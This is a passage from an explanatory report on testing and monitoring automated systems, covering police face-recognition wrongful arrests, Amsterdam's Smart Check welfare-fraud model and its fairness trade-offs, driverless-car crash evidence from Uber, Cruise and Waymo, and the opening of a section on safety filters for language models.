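A more accurate algorithm would prevent some of these arrests by ranking the real culprit higher or returning nobody. But many American searches return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, whatever the algorithm's accuracy. A better algorithm may even find a closer lookalike, making the false match harder for a witness or officer to spot.

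Even if error rates were equal across racial groups, Black people in England and Wales would still be more likely to appear in search results by mistake, because they are arrested at more than twice the rate of White people and so are more likely to have a photograph in the custody database. Deleting photographs that police have no right to keep would completely protect the people in them from false matches in the database, without requiring better software.

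Rules on how police use face recognition address the causes of the arrests more directly, but a rule that a match is only a lead has already proved too weak. The report that named Robert Williams carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification or grounds for arrest. The Washington Post found 15 police departments in 12 states that had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence, often against their own policies.

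Detroit adopted more specific rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. Police there may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. They must also review the cases since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. These rules target the step that failed in the Williams and Woodruff cases, and outsiders can check whether police have followed them. No study has yet compared wrongful arrests before and after such rules, and a change would be hard to detect with so few known cases.

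Some campaigners want police to stop using face recognition. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. A ban would end wrongful arrests from face searches. It would also end correct identifications, and police would rely more on witnesses and tip-offs, which have often put innocent people in prison. To know whether a ban would reduce wrongful arrests overall, we would need the error rates of investigations that use a face search and of similar investigations that don't, and no police force has published both.

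The company audits provide level 1 evidence, since they used a fixed set of photographs. The NPL's tests are closer to level 2, and the fall in possible matches after the threshold rose is level 4. Individual wrongful arrests show that the harm is real, but nobody has measured whether any repair reduced it. In Britain, the diagnostic test revealed the fault and police adopted a partial remedy within weeks, but they dropped it a month later because it produced fewer leads.

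## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias before using it, whereas British police learned that their face search was biased when they were already using it. Amsterdam began developing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city found and corrected bias, tried the corrected model on real applicants in 2023, and then abandoned the project.

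The city had good reason to be careful. Over six years, Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Most of these parents were migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

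### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and payments can stop during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

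Smart Check would take over the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from each data point so staff can see what produced a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, one employee would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

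The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents welfare recipients, did not. The city responded to the council's objections by using fewer data points and dropping age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case was "worth investigating". These labels depended on the judgement of city staff, which the city admitted was subjective. If staff had been too suspicious of one group, the model could reproduce that bias. The sample was also unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers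 flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses a series of questions to help developers choose a fairness measure. If being selected by a system can hurt people, as being investigated can, developers should compare false positives across groups. They can divide the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the group's size, by the number of people in it who should not be flagged, or by the number of people in it who were flagged. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

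The chosen measure was also easier to calculate, because the city had to investigate only the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing for how many of the unflagged people an investigation would have found something.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated several measures for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
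| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city could have chosen the last measure and reported a bias in the opposite direction.

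Passing a statistical test would not have settled whether the system was lawful either. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that lawyers and data scientists often can't tell how far statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict arises when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people with the label. It became famous through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups.

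Both findings can be true, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. For a group with base rate *p*,

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate).

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the miss rate is the share of real cases the model fails to flag. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4.

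| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People worth investigating | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 40 |
| People with nothing to find | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 120 / 700 = 17% | 40 / 900 = 4% |

Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 4% at the same precision would mean missing about 84% of its real cases instead of 40%. Amsterdam's measure also conflicts with equalizing false positive rates. If the model wrongly flagged 40 people in each group, the city would call it fair, but it would have flagged 5.7% of the people with nothing to find in the first group and 4.4% in the second.

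A related result covers risk scores without any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the label should get the same average score *x* in both groups, and people who don't should get the same average score *y*. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

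*p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, which gives *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must also be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so Amsterdam could not have avoided the conflict by leaving the decisions to its caseworkers.

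Some of the gaps may have been avoidable. The figures for Smart Check's first model imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others, but these are the rates at which staff assigned the label. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference is an error. A better label, like the one researchers found for the health-risk score, might then have narrowed several gaps at once. The city's handbook tells developers to ask whether they trust their labels, and to look for another approach if they don't.

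### Reweighting the training cases

In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the first model was biased according to the measure they had chosen. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

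The analysts tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting, which changes how much each training case counts. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, 600 are Western, 400 are non-Western, and 480 of the 1,000 are worth investigating.

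| Group and label | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 1.20 | 288 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.36 = 0.87 | 312 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.80 | 192 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.16 = 1.30 | 208 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases are labelled worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 48% in both groups (288 / 600 and 192 / 400), so nationality no longer predicts the label.

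Ionescu and colleagues show that, in a logistic regression that uses the group as an input, this shifts the total behind each person's score towards the overall rate, by the same amount for everyone in a group. In the invented data, a Western applicant's score of 0.50 would rise to 0.58, and a non-Western applicant's score of 0.60 would fall to 0.48. With a threshold of 0.56, only the non-Western applicant would be above it before the shift, and only the Western applicant afterwards.

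Smart Check could not be corrected so directly because nationality was not among its inputs. A correction could only change how the model used inputs that correlate with nationality, such as housing history. Other people share those features, so their scores change too. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects on each group may be harder to predict in such cases.

Reweighting worked by the city's measure, making wrong flags about equally common among Western and non-Western applicants, and among Dutch and non-Dutch ones. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap also widened. The city had not checked for bias against parents, and Lighthouse Reports found it only later.

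A simulation by Ionescu and colleagues suggests that such side effects are easy to overlook. They reweighted 3,000 artificial datasets in which about 13.5% of a minority group and 10% of the majority were real cases. The share of real cases missed in the minority rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. They were concerned with medicine, where a missed patient goes untreated. In a fraud check, the harm falls on the other group, whose members get higher scores and more needless investigations.

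### The pilot

The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's tests, so the city went ahead with a live pilot in mid-2023. Smart Check scored almost 1,600 real applications, and its flags now had consequences for applicants.

The model was meant to reduce investigations, but it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Its bias had also reversed. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, by the city's measure.

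| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| After reweighting | About equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, because people worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. This probably explains the excess of flags. In data where half the cases have the label, a score of 0.56 means odds of about 1.27 to 1. If the true share is 7%, the odds fall to 1.27 × (7 / 93), or about 0.10, a probability of about 9%. This rough calculation treats the caseworkers' 7% as the true rate, which it may not be, but it shows that the error was large. The city could have fixed it by raising the threshold.

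The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting was fitted to past investigations, so it would have overcorrected if nationality groups differed less among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing error rates between groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged 80 women and about 66 men, a difference that chance could easily produce.

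The way flags were labelled may also have contributed to the measured bias against Dutch applicants. A flag counted as wrong if an investigator found nothing worth pursuing. If investigators found fault more readily with non-Dutch applicants, they would record fewer wrong flags against them, which would make any system look biased against Dutch applicants. The pilot and the caseworkers showed the same pattern, which may be relevant.

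The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports states that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center story describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

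### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about another year to test and improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later told the city council that he would have found such a biased pilot very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

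The team had a reasonable case for more testing, since the threshold was easy to fix and the sample was small. But a longer pilot would have put more people through needless investigations to improve a model that had shown no advantage over caseworkers. The city could have avoided this by continuing to score applications without acting on the scores, as hospitals can with sepsis models. It would then have learned less about the people the model flagged, unless investigators looked into their cases without consequences for them, as they had when the city tested the first model.

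Groot Wassink's decision returned the work to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. The city had promised a report on bias among caseworkers but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

### Did the tools work?

The tools arguably worked. The city found one fault through bias tests before the model affected anyone and another through monitoring within months, and it acted on both. It also measured its caseworkers by the same standard, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. Few outsiders get to examine such systems, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use.

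On the opposing reading, the tools failed, because years of work and a well-known remedy did not produce a fair model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a city that followed every piece of advice on responsible AI and still got a system that was biased and no better than its staff. The early tests were also falsely reassuring. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states that the system treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than a staff member can.

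The evidence supports the first reading for monitoring and the second for reweighting. Only the live test showed that the repair had not lasted, and it subjected some applicants to investigations they should not have faced. The fairness theorems show that a model can't satisfy every measure at once, but they don't explain why this one failed on the single measure the city had chosen. Fairness was not the only problem, since even a perfectly fair version would have had to find errors better than caseworkers did.

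### The case against building it at all

Some critics thought no amount of testing could have justified Smart Check. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off without anyone noticing. Each added characteristic multiplies the number of such groups and leaves fewer people in each, so there is soon too little data to test them all. More fundamentally, he objected to a government judging people by predictions drawn from past behaviour. Amnesty International (2023) argued that experience shows it is almost impossible to build such systems without bias or discrimination.

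The difficulty of removing bias from models is a weak argument on its own for banning them, because bias is hard to remove from caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a model applies the same mistake to every application, while caseworkers' mistakes vary more. But a model is also easier to test and correct, so this difference doesn't settle whether to ban it.

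The Participation Council's argument about proportion is stronger because it would hold even for an unbiased model. The council said about 3% of applications were fraudulent and considered it disproportionate to score everyone to find them. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and only 3% commit fraud, at least four in seven flags fall on people who have not committed fraud. A better model could reduce that number, but it would still screen every applicant.

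Reweighting can't answer this kind of objection, which a Dutch court had also raised about SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. In February 2020 the court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between catching fraud and the right to privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025).

De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. Such a model would also make mistakes, and make them more often for some groups than others, but people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

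The city's early tests reach level 3 because investigators checked the first model's flags without consequences for applicants. The pilot reaches level 4, but nobody measured whether applicants were better off afterwards. The bias tests found the fault, but the repair failed in live use. Monitoring then led the city to stop a model that was causing needless investigations, though the caseworkers' own bias remained uncorrected.

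## Driverless cars: testing for rare events and counting crashes

Amsterdam learned within months that its welfare model was failing, because the pilot produced many mistakes to count. Road deaths are too rare per mile for a carmaker to learn that quickly, and testing should prevent them in the first place. Developers of driverless cars therefore test them in dangerous situations in simulators and on test tracks. Driverless taxis have now also driven enough miles for researchers to compare how often they and human drivers injure people.

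### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

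Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object, such as driving along its lane, and from the object's earlier positions. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and predicted that they would stay where they were.

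| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
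| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A few successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but each new classification erased them.

By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in such emergencies the software held back its braking for one second without warning the operator. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

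The recorded speeds suggest that a correct prediction when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, would have saved her. The car was then about 50 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Even with those limits, it could have stopped in about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only 22 metres away and needed about 40. This rough calculation ignores any delay in the brakes.

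Uber's test-car operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training included driving towards motorised dummies. The cars had covered the same route about 50,000 times. But the software was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and more laps would not have changed that unless someone had tested how it responded to them.

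The human safeguards were weak too. The operator had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown her inattention. It had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the braking system's radar and Uber's own could interfere with each other.

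Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, varying Herzberg's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for people crossing anywhere and brake at once in an emergency. In Uber's simulation, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Both companies had an interest in these results. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and Uber tested the new software on the crash it had designed the software to prevent, which is much easier than testing it on an unfamiliar crash.

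### Sensors, unfamiliar objects and rehearsed crashes

Driverless cars carry several kinds of sensor because each works badly in different conditions. Cameras can read signs but need light. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so both work in the dark. In Tempe, Herzberg became visible on the forward camera only about two seconds before impact, while the radar had detected her more than three seconds earlier. The extra sensors gave the car more time to react, but that time was lost because the software combined their signals badly.

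Developers also try to make software recognise when an object is unfamiliar, which is one way to cope with distribution shift. A simple method reports "unknown" if no category gets a high enough score. Uber's software had a category for unknown objects but treated them as stationary. A car should drive more cautiously near an unfamiliar object, because the object's movements are hard to predict.

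In April 2026 an empty taxi from Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but still drove in. The Miami Herald reported that this happened in San Antonio. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary fix, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

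Simulation lets developers test responses like these without putting anyone in danger. Engineers use crash records to work out where everyone was and how fast they were moving, then simulate the scene with the software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

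The 82% figure is more informative because it depends on how well the software reacts to someone else's mistake. Software can avoid causing many crashes just by obeying speed limits and never being drunk. Reconstructions cover only the kinds of crash that human drivers have had, so they can miss mistakes that no human driver would make.

In staged tests, developers create a conflict, for example by moving a dummy into the car's path on a closed track. Waymo compares how well its software avoids collisions with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Waymo (2023) cited these tests and its crash reconstructions as evidence of safety when the company's cars had driven only a million miles without anyone at the wheel.

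### When the car has to stop

A fallback manoeuvre is what a car does when its software can't safely continue, usually stopping or pulling over. Uber's test car relied on its operator to take over in an emergency. Waymo's taxis have nobody at the wheel, so the software has to bring the car to a safe stop itself.

Stopping safely can be hard. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

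Pulling over made the injuries worse in this case, although it is usually safer than blocking traffic. The software needed to detect a person under the car, or stay still if it could not rule that out. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this behaviour. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

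### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. Their report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, used a binomial model, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The model treats each mile as a separate trial with the same small chance *r* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then

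(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*).

For 95% confidence, the run must be so long that a car as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20) / *r* = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. If one death occurred during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Supporting some stronger claims would take hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe before it goes on sale.

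In practice the problem is worse, because developers keep changing the software and the old miles may not apply to the new version. The miles also aren't independent, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single fault can cause many failures on one day.

A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and these can justify some confidence in advance. Suppose a car is either ten times as safe as a human driver or twice as dangerous, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who first put the chance that it was dangerous at 50% should now put it at about 11%, while someone who started at 10% should put it at about 1.4%. The result should reassure both of them,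 but their conclusions still depend heavily on how good the earlier evidence was, as the researcher acknowledges.

Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled different release dates and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The finding supports early release only if the cars are at least slightly safer, which is hard to establish with so few miles.

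Counting serious injuries as well as deaths gives an answer much sooner. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause a serious injury or death. By the same formula, driving about 14 million miles (3.00 / 0.21) without such a crash would be enough to show that driverless cars have a lower rate.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas.

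| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common. All these figures include crashes that another driver caused. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which were only 48% less common, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. One likely reason is that a careful driver can do little to avoid a car approaching from behind.

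Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. Waymo's figures, a 95% reduction and an estimated 55 crashes avoided, imply that its cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could have been higher or lower by chance, so the true reduction probably lies between about 85% and 99%.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a reliable comparison. At the average US rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would be only borderline evidence of an improvement.

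The human benchmark is a more serious source of doubt than chance. Waymo's researchers start from police reports of crashes in the same counties, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The human rate also varies between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. If human drivers everywhere had the Phoenix rate, Waymo's overall rate would be 66% lower than theirs.

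Insurance claims offer a partial check, since they don't depend on police reports. In a study of 3.8 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, Waymo's taxis had 76% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and no claims for injury. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer claims for damage and 92% fewer for injury. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. Swiss Re is a separate company with experience in pricing risk, but Waymo took part in both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

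Outsiders can check some of this work because Waymo's researchers published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and the regulator publishes the crash reports, but the mileage figures come from Waymo. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the taxis stay on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and because the worst crashes are rare. These limits don't account for the lower injury rate on those roads, but they are good reasons not to expect the same rate in a snowy city or on a freeway, which the comparison doesn't include.

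Driverless taxis may also prevent fewer injuries than their lower crash rate per mile suggests. If a taxi drives 1.5 miles for every mile of human driving it replaces, because it travels empty between passengers, an 82% reduction per mile driven becomes a 73% reduction per mile replaced. If a ride replaces a bus journey instead of a car journey, it may not prevent any crash.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. In Atlanta, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a taxi stopped and then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off.

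Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes the fault to a software version dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. Because of this change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

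Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and by 17 November every car had the corrected software. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Crash statistics could not have revealed this fault in time. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the fault was widespread. At Waymo's usual rate, the expected number of crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance is about 0.2. Even if the update had tripled the rate, the expected number would still have been below one. Field monitoring and outside reports could expose the fault without a crash, and cameras on school buses' stop arms made some of the violations easy to prove.

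Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when school buses pick up and drop off children. In November 2025, the regulator wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The violations continued after the repair. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. Correcting the software's predictions could not prevent this error, because the remote worker made it. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that five other vehicles did so during the same stop.

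In November 2026 the regulator opened an investigation into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo finished installing the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That may mean later changes worked, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and police act on it.

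A separate investigation concerns a Waymo taxi that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. NHTSA noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. A crash count records this as one minor injury, but a useful safety investigation must also examine whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

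### Closed freeways

Waymo's problems on freeways followed a similar course. On six occasions in April 2026, five of them on the same day, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing ramps that led to roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Some had failed to recognise the roadworks, and some had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

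Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). But on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered another closed section, near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also reports that a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred at Burlingame. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

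These incidents show that a company can have a low injury rate on city streets and still repeatedly fail to fix a dangerous fault.

### Which tool deserves the credit?

The comparison with human drivers measures the combined effect of everything about Waymo's service. The earlier simulations and staged tests could account for part of the lower injury rate, but so could many other factors. The cars have several kinds of sensor and detailed maps, keep to speed limits, never get tired and can call on remote workers. Waymo also chooses where they drive and keeps them off some roads in bad weather.

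To measure one tool's contribution, researchers must compare similar cars with and without it. They can do this for automatic emergency braking because carmakers have sold many cars both ways, and Waymo cites research showing that it roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. No such comparison exists for Waymo's simulations or its detection of unfamiliar objects. Waymo is unlikely to put untested software on the road to create one, but it could publish how many faults each kind of test found before release and how many were discovered only in traffic.

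Waymo's injury figures are level 5 evidence for its service as a whole on city streets. The evidence for individual tools is mostly level 3, from simulations run by the companies themselves. Live monitoring reaches level 4 because it found the school-bus and freeway faults before anyone was hurt and led to repairs within weeks, but the cars went on passing school buses and driving into roadworks.

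## Filters that stop language models from helping with dangerous tasks

Companies that run chatbots have to deal with customers who want to do harm, as well as with accidents. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text covers chemistry, virology and computer security, so a model that helps a student could also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers add filters meant to block dangerous help and let everything else through.

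### The danger and the layers of defence

The main worry is that a model could give amateurs help that once only experts could provide. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the best models scored almost 90% higher than PhD-level experts on questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments. In computer security, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks in 2025, up from less than 9% in late 2023. By April 2026, two models had completed one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

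Developers use several layers of defence:

- Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it.
- Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests.
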